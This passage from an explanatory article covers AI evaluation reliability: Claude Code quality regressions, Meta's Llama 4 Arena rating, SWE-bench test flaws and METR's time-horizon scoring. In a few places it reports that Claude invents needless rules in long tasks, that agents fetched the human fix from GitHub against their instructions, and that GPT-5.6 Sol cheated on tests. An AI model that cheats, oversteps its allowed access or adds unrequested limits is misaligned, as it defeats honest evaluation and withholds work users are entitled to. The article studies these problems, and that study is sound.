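Engineers can also run each task several times. In Miller's example, where task difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of a model's average score. He also warns about groups of related tasks, such as several questions on one passage. On one reading benchmark, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error.

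All these numbers are based on reading "3%" as three percentage points, but Anthropic doesn't specify this. If it means 3% of a 70% score, or 2.1 points, each comparison requires about twice as many tasks.

Customers who run their own tests face the same statistical limits. The outside tracker in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs 50 coding tasks a day directly in Claude Code. With one day's results it can detect only a change of about 13.8 points, but with 1,400 results it can detect 2.3. (The second figure is lower than the table would suggest, probably because the tracker treats the old pass rate as known exactly.) Even 13.8 may be optimistic, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Position* (2025) that the standard formula understates uncertainty on small benchmarks, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. A tracker like this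 one would therefore have been unlikely to confirm the length limit's effect in the four days before Anthropic removed it. Its advantage over a larger test that only calls the API is that it runs the product customers use.

### Why the complaints were hard to read

Anthropic had the users' complaints all along, but it says in both postmortems that it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. This is partly an excuse, but it has some merit. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the August 2025 fault notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

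Chance alone can produce many reports that Claude has deteriorated. If 100,000 people each give Claude ten tasks a day and it succeeds at 70% of them, about 4,700 people will see at least six failures on an average day, even though the model hasn't changed. Some of them will reasonably conclude that it has got worse, and they can all post about it on the same forum.

New releases prompt further complaints. Maier (2026) notes in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that users called Opus 4.7 worse than its predecessor and that complaints about Opus 5 began within a week of its launch. Such complaints can still have a basis. Anyone who used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days was also subject to the length limit, so they could have correctly noticed that the product had become worse but mistakenly blamed the new model.

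Detailed evidence from users could also be disputed. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which InfoQ reports showed Claude moving from researching first to editing first, with less reasoning. An analysis estimated that thinking depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that a transcript may lack reasoning only because Claude Code no longer displays it. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. The postmortem doesn't support the 67% figure, because late February was before any of the three changes, but the symptoms Laurenzo described fit the causes Anthropic later found.

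Users who are doubted for too long stop trusting the explanation when it comes. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. Outsiders can't rule this out, though Anthropic says it wanted to reduce users' cost of resuming a session, not its own. Even if the motive was to save Anthropic money, the change wouldn't be gaming, since nobody made it to improve a test score.

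### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic switched to an exact version of top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

The faults of 2026 lay in the software between the API and the user, where continuous tests of the API would not have exposed them, so the second set of remedies deals with the product. More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code. Anthropic will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations. Any change that could reduce intelligence will get a "soak period", in which engineers leave it running for a time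 before expanding it, followed by a gradual rollout. Anthropic also found that its automated code reviewer could have caught the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The public evidence that Anthropic follows these rules is encouraging but thin. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week sprint in August in which engineers put risky changes behind switches they could turn off, and gave the riskiest to employees first. The team says that none of the changes caused an incident for customers. But the sprint was about speed, which engineers could measure with exact counts of processor instructions instead of noisy timings, and there is no equally exact measure of the quality of an answer.

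Anthropic made medium effort the default again for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, but this time it had compared the setting with what customers were used to. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the new model at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in coding and knowledge work.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle, because a server can automatically count failed requests but not answers that are slightly worse than they should be. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced a rise in failed requests at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40.

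Complaints of that second kind returned the same month, when users said that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution, saying that in long tasks Claude makes up extra rules and keeps them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work, and was preparing a fix. Meanwhile, it advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

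Arbus also acknowledged that in June, Anthropic had secretly restricted some of Fable 5's answers about language-model research, to stop people from using it to build other AI models. The company withdrew the restrictions after two days and said it would tell users when it blocks or redirects a request. Users who suspected deliberate interference in June were partly right, which will make it harder for Anthropic to convince them that the next accidental bug is an accident.

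## The Llama 4 model that was ranked but not released

Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and publicised a high rating from a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta did not release. The released version later ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard. This case is closer to gaming than the faults in Claude, which were accidents and didn't improve any of Anthropic's scores.

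### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both. The models' names appear only afterwards, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

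Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A)).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and Arena rescales them into ratings *R* that look like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, 400 points mean odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes

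P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A model rated 1417 should beat one rated 1317 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. A model with a 17-point lead should win only 52% of them.

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for answer length, headers, bold text and lists to the calculation. Their length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the model. Length had by far the largest effect. The correction is imperfect, since explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

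### What Meta publicised and what it released

Meta's launch text, which Willison reproduces, advertised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed the rating described the model they could download. When they tried it, they noticed it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

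In response, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the released version to its leaderboard. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta had not interpreted its policy as Arena expects providers to, and should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena also promised to update the policy. By 12 April, the released Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

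Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls the reply somewhat evasive, but points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher benchmark scores.

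### Why a second run on the same leaderboard settled the question

Both versions were tested in the same way, with similar voters and prompts, so the main difference between the two results was the model. Other benchmarks could not have shown this so clearly. The Decoder found that the Llama 4 models did well on standard tests but struggled with long inputs. That weakness might raise doubts about the second-place ranking, but it wouldn't show that the rating was misleading, because a model can be pleasant to talk to and still lose track of a long document. Outsiders also couldn't run other benchmarks on the experimental version. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*, for example, combines results from more than 42 benchmarks, but those results are for the released model.

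Style probably explains part of the fall. Arena later extended its style correction to emoji and tone, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the experimental Maverick dropped in rank after this change. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that a 100-point lead would predict. Arena warns that this does not prove that tone caused the wins, since better answers may tend to be more positive.

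The votes for the experimental version probably reflected voters' preferences accurately, but people misinterpreted that approval, as they did with users' approval of GPT-4o later that month.

### The private variants

Also in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much testing could precede one published rating. They examined about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

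Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected another 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, prompting the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, compared with 10 from Google. They also found 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for images.

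The count of 27 relies on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Seven of the 27 named Meta in four answers or fewer. Even if those seven were not Meta's, the company would still have tested 20 variants. Singh and colleagues may also have missed some, since the answers of another 14 anonymous models never identified their maker.

### How choosing the best variant inflates its score

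Testing several variants can help a developer find a better model. But every rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the variant with the highest score is also likely to have been lucky. Suppose a model's true rating is 1300 and each test gives either 1290 or 1310, with equal probability. A single test gives 1300 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, the published score is 1310 three times out of four and averages 1305.

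Real errors are closer to a bell curve. The table below assumes that each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which roughly matches the intervals Singh and colleagues report for one of their models. In the last two columns, the variants also differ in true strength by a similar amount.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: points by which the best score exceeds the true rating | Different variants: best score's lead over the average | Part of that lead that is real |
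|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 |

To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the copies, although a 17-point gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win only 52% of the time. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

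They also simulated the effect for up to 50 variants with an average rating of 1200, but they describe the result inconsistently. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on either figure, because the expected highest score of two or more variants is above their expected average whenever the scores vary.

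### What Arena disputed

Arena rejected the figure of 100 points. It said the gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to put into their simulation. It estimated that a provider gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

A rough calculation supports that estimate. With 3,000 votes, no ties and evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies should score about 14 points too high. But new votes remove only the part of a lead that is due to luck. If a developer picks the variant with the most cheerful tone and voters like that tone, the higher rating will last. Arena considers this useful because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair as long as the voters' favourite is also the best model for the people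 who will use it.

Arena also said that the ratings of the identical copies fell within each other's margins of error, so they showed no real difference. This is true, but a developer that tests the same model twice can still keep the higher rating, even though it is higher only by chance.

Arena and the study disagree about how much of the data open models received, largely because they define "open" differently. The study put the share at under 9%, and Arena objected that it was 40.9%. The study's figure covers only fully open-source models. If models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download, are included, the study's figures add up to 38.6%.

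Arena had a stronger objection to the claim that training on its data can improve performance by 112%. That figure comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They measured the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts where a language model judges the responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the new model.

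The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favoured large companies under an unstated policy. Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as its system had room for, that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, do describe tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow several variants, so some providers may not have known they could test more than one.

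In its first response, Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

### What is still unknown about Meta's intent

Meta gained publicity from a score that its released model could not match. This is a form of gaming by the developer, even if the experimental version earned its votes fairly. It's harder to say whether Meta meant to mislead anyone.

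There are some grounds for suspecting that Meta meant to deceive people. It had customised the experimental version for human preference, tested many variants and put the best-known leaderboard's rating in its launch text. But if Meta had planned a deception, it would probably have expected to be caught, because it disclosed that the rating came from an experimental chat version and published the released model's weights, which let anyone check the difference within days.

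Meta may also have had ordinary reasons to release a plainer model. Developers building products on Llama might not want a chatty model that fills its answers with emoji. But if so, Meta also had a reason not to advertise the chatty model's rating. Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had picked the experimental version because it scored highest.

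### The rules since then

Arena now lists only models that the public can use, apart from short previews before a release. For a preview, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires the provider to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could have kept the experimental Maverick on the leaderboard only by releasing that version as well.

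Arena still lets providers test several variants privately and shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public and for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena's policy includes neither, and the only limit stated in it is the capacity of Arena's system.

Arena has changed how it presents the winner's score. In its reply to the study, it had planned to mark a score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten variants had been in testing at once. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule it introduced in September 2025 applies to any model that went through anonymous testing, but it marks the score as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes rather than a set number.

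Arena's default text leaderboard now controls for style, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena's *FAQ* mentions style control but not the correction for tone. Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases it had found in a new kind of battle. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

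Arena also has a new commercial interest in the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it announced a paid evaluation service whose intended customers include those companies (LMArena, 2025).

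## SWE-bench tests compared with maintainers' judgement

Coding benchmarks score models by whether their code passes software tests, but the programmers who maintain real projects often reject code that has passed every test. The scores look more objective than Arena's ratings because a test either passes or fails, while Arena's ratings depend on voters' taste, which a cheerful tone can sway. Developers routinely quote coding benchmark scores when they release a model.

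### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code in repositories and report faults, called issues. A developer can respond to an issue by proposing a change, called a pull request or PR, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it into the official code. For each task, the agent gets the text of an issue that a human has since fixed and the repository as it was before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

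The harness applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent doesn't see. The first group failed before the human fix and must now pass. The second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The best-known version is SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed those that seemed unclear or unfair (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

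SWE-bench's tests can pass a patch that a maintainer would reject, or fail one that a maintainer would accept. Suppose a function `average(values)` crashes when the list is empty, and the issue asks for it to return 0. The hidden test checks `average([])`. One agent adds `if values == []: return 0`, which passes. The function still crashes on an empty tuple, another kind of Python sequence, so a maintainer would send the patch back. A second agent writes `if not values: return 0`, which handles both. But if the human developer had put the fix in a new function called `safe_mean`, and the tests imported that function by name, the second agent's patch would fail because it doesn't define `safe_mean`, which the issue never mentioned.

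Real tasks have the same faults. In one task from pylint, a Python code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue doesn't mention. Many valid solutions therefore fail before the tests check their behaviour.

### METR's first comparison

METR, which evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, whose developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic harness, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

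One of the four was a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. It passed all 26 test cases and did the same job as the human version. But the agent had not written adequate tests or documentation, had left formatting problems, and had ignored an existing function that would have made the code shorter. The reviewers thought a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. They estimated 26 minutes for the passing patches as a group, about a third of the time a developer needed to do the whole task. They call these estimates very rough.

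Four passing patches are too few to support a general claim. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that a sample of four included no mergeable patches. Both projects also have very high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers.

### What the maintainers accepted

For its next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed the patches as they would at work, except that they ignored missing tests and could not run the project's automatic checks.

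Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures make it possible to work out the underlying averages. If *P* is the share of issues on which a model passes the tests and *M* is the share on which the maintainers would merge its patch, then

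*P* − *M* = 34.9 and *P* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2.

This gives a *P* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers would have merged about two in five of the patches that passed.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of the projects' public history, and accepted them for that reason. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models and makes the gap look smaller.

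Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. The tests could not detect the second kind of fault, which matters when a developer compares models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60, 61 and 63 passing patches in the study, so they would score almost the same on the benchmark. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, and it describes the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 as mostly better code quality.

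The size of the gap depends on who is reviewing. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the person was stricter. METR's estimate of the length of task that Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time also falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers' judgement replaces the tests.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the style complaints. METR also found signs that the merge rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but it considers this evidence weak. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study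 dates from September 2025, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

### OpenAI's audit of the failures

METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed the tests, while OpenAI investigated why others failed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one human patch for the mathematics library sympy had resolved three issues. The agent is given only one of these issues, but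 the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that had already given o3 trouble. The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier, after inspecting 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed.

METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This result and the audit's can both be right, because a test that would reject a correct patch doesn't change the outcome if the agent's patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. With one case in 27, the true rate of issues where the tests rejected a valid fix could plausibly be as high as 19%.

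### Answers that models remembered or looked up

The 82 faulty tasks would cap scores at about 84% if they were impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination probably helps most on tasks like this, where a model will fail if it works only from the issue and has not seen the required name in the fix.

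OpenAI then tested three models for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

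Agents could also find the answer during the test. Programmers use a tool called git to store every version of a project, and some of SWE-bench's repositories still contained versions from after the fix. The benchmark's developers had tried to remove these versions, and they corrected the bug after discovering that recent models could still reach them. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the human patch on GitHub. METR excluded these runs as cheating because the agents' instructions allowed them to use the internet but not to look at any code later than the starting version.

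Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tried to measure the effect of such shortcuts. It reran two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, after deleting the git history and blocking nearly all network access, and reported a growing gap between the standard and stricter scores. Cursor has an interest in this result because it has a competing benchmark built from private code, but the method is sound and other evaluators can repeat it.

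### The replacement that OpenAI withdrew

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July with *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

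A score of 80.3% means the model solved 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes could be incomplete fixes that got through because the tests checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. On those tasks, the model may have guessed well or remembered the fix, or the engineers may have judged some of the tests too harshly.

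Scale, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, has since revised the benchmark. According to Morph, a vendor that tracks the scores, Scale released a validated version with 642 tasks on 22 September.

### How much the harness changes a score

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In the examples that Brand and Denain collected earlier, GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2%, and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in their own harness and 57.6% in the one DeepSeek used. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap of about six points between two separate runs of 500 tasks is enough to be statistically significant.

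Part of the reason is that harnesses give agents different tools. Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks because they could not use the tools correctly. They also note that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others.

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring the best a model can do. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same harness. For a release decision, the most useful harness is probably the one customers will get. Scores also become hard to compare over time when evaluators improve their own software. Epoch AI did this in February 2026, according to a warning on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

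### Whether developers act on a review comment

Reviews by maintainers are slow and expensive, so METR covered only 95 issues. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gets a cheaper version of the same judgement from live use of AI tools that review code and comment on pull requests. It counts a comment as useful if the developer then changes the code to address it.

The data comes from more than 500,000 public pull requests and covers 18 tools. A language model lists the tool's suggestions and the problems that the developer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. The tool's precision is the share of its suggestions that match a fix. In more than half of the pull requests, no human did anything after the tool's review, so the comments may have been bad or nobody may have read them. The researchers exclude these pull requests and some others, keeping 41% of the data.

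Experts rated 150 comments from 11 tools to test whether developers' actions reflect the quality of the comments. The experts saw the code but not whether the benchmark had counted the comment as useful. They judged that 60.7% of the comments identified a real problem. The table compares the tools' results, with ranks in brackets. The last column is the square of the difference between a tool's two ranks.

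| Tool | Comments rated | Accurate, according to experts | Precision, from developers' actions | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 85.7% (1) | 71.1% (1) | 0 |
| Augment | 8 | 75.0% (2) | 57.1% (4) | 4 |
| Greptile | 14 | 71.4% (3) | 56.8% (6) | 9 |
| Cubic | 6 | 66.7% (4.5) | 63.5% (2) | 6.25 |
| Gemini | 15 | 66.7% (4.5) | 51.5% (9) | 20.25 |
| Copilot | 19 | 63.2% (6) | 58.5% (3) | 9 |
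| Claude | 18 | 61.1% (7) | 52.4% (8) | 1 |
| Sourcery | 10 | 60.0% (8) | 55.7% (7) | 1 |
| Devin | 7 | 57.1% (9) | 56.9% (5) | 16 |
| CodeRabbit | 32 | 53.1% (10) | 45.3% (11) | 1 |
| Qodo | 14 | 35.7% (11) | 48.8% (10) | 1 |

The squares add up to 68.5. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is then

ρ = 1 − (6 × 68.5) / (11 × (11² − 1)) ≈ 0.689.

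A small correction for the tie between Cubic and Gemini gives the published correlation of 0.688. The correlation measures how similarly the two methods rank the tools, not the share of comments on which experts and developers agreed. It is imprecise because there are only 11 tools. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be from about 0.15 to 0.91. Some of the experts' percentages are based on very few comments, such as six for Cubic.

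Zhang and colleagues report a second correlation of almost the same size, 0.69, between precision in live use and precision on a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts had labelled 136 issues. But they found almost no correlation (−0.05) for F1, a score that combines precision with the share of real problems a tool catches. Developers fix what matters to them at the time, whereas experts try to list everything that is wrong, so the two methods differ in what counts as a missed problem. Live data therefore helps somewhat in judging whether a tool's comments are worth reading, but it is a poor guide to how much the tool overlooks.

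The live data is good at detecting change. It showed eight sudden shifts in tools' scores, five of which matched the companies' published release notes. For five of the eight, the researchers also had results on the fixed set from before and after the shift. In all five, those results moved in the same direction as the live score, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

The researchers expect the benchmark to be hard to game because a company would have to influence what thousands of developers do. They still list five ways a company could try. It could, for example, put its tool only in projects that accept everything, or set up projects that ignore a competitor's tool. To limit both, the benchmark counts at most 50 pull requests from the same author, project and tool, and has an optional filter for projects with several contributors. A company could also improve its tool only for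 a known measurement period, but the benchmark runs continuously and would show the score falling afterwards. The tool could also write comments to suit the language model that does the matching, but human experts should rate those comments poorly.

The defence against the fifth method, flooding developers with trivial suggestions, is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers will ignore such suggestions and that the tool's precision will fall. But developers may well accept trivial suggestions because doing so takes no effort, which would raise precision. The matching model is instructed to skip most changes that affect only formatting, which partly addresses this problem. The researchers admit that their internal checks would not reveal it if developers acted on easy suggestions rather than useful ones.

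Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks. They disclose this and have published their code and a sample of the data.

### Which causes could explain METR's gap

A coding score can differ from a maintainer's judgement for several reasons, and an evaluator can test for each of them separately:

| Cause | Effect on the score | How to check |
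|---|---|---|
| Tests that are too strict | Too low | Have engineers read patches that failed |
| Tests that check too little | Too high | Have engineers read patches that passed |
| Contamination | Too high | Use new or private tasks of similar difficulty |
| Exploited loopholes | Too high | Read transcripts, and rerun without git history or network access |
| Qualities that the tests never measured | Accurate, but easy to misinterpret | Have maintainers review patches and give their reasons |

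The check for contamination is the hardest to interpret, because it is hard to know whether two sets of tasks are equally difficult. Morph lists the model Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and 51.5% on a private set of commercial code. The ten-point gap could come from contamination or from the private tasks being harder.

Some of these causes are unlikely to explain much of the 24-point gap in METR's study. Overly strict tests lower the test score, which would narrow the gap. Contamination and copied fixes raise the test score, but a patch that reproduces the human fix should usually satisfy a maintainer too, so both scores would rise. However, an agent that remembers only a function's name could still gain on the tests alone. The most likely causes are therefore tests that check too little and qualities that the tests don't measure.

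If maintainers reject patches because of their style, the developer may only need to add a few lines about the project's conventions to the prompt, and has little reason to delay a release. If the patches leave the fault in place or break other code, the SWE-bench score has overstated what the model can do, and the developer needs better tests before it can trust the next score.

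## How METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

When an evaluator catches a model cheating, it has to decide how to score those runs. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating runs were scored. METR considered none of its estimates reliable and judged the model by other evidence.

### How METR turns test results into hours

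The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who finish it, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

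P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about 50% of the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of solving a particular one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

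To fit the curve well, METR needs tasks that the model can't do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little data to set an upper limit on its estimate. METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

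The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when the model's results improve. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without those failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### Three estimates for one model

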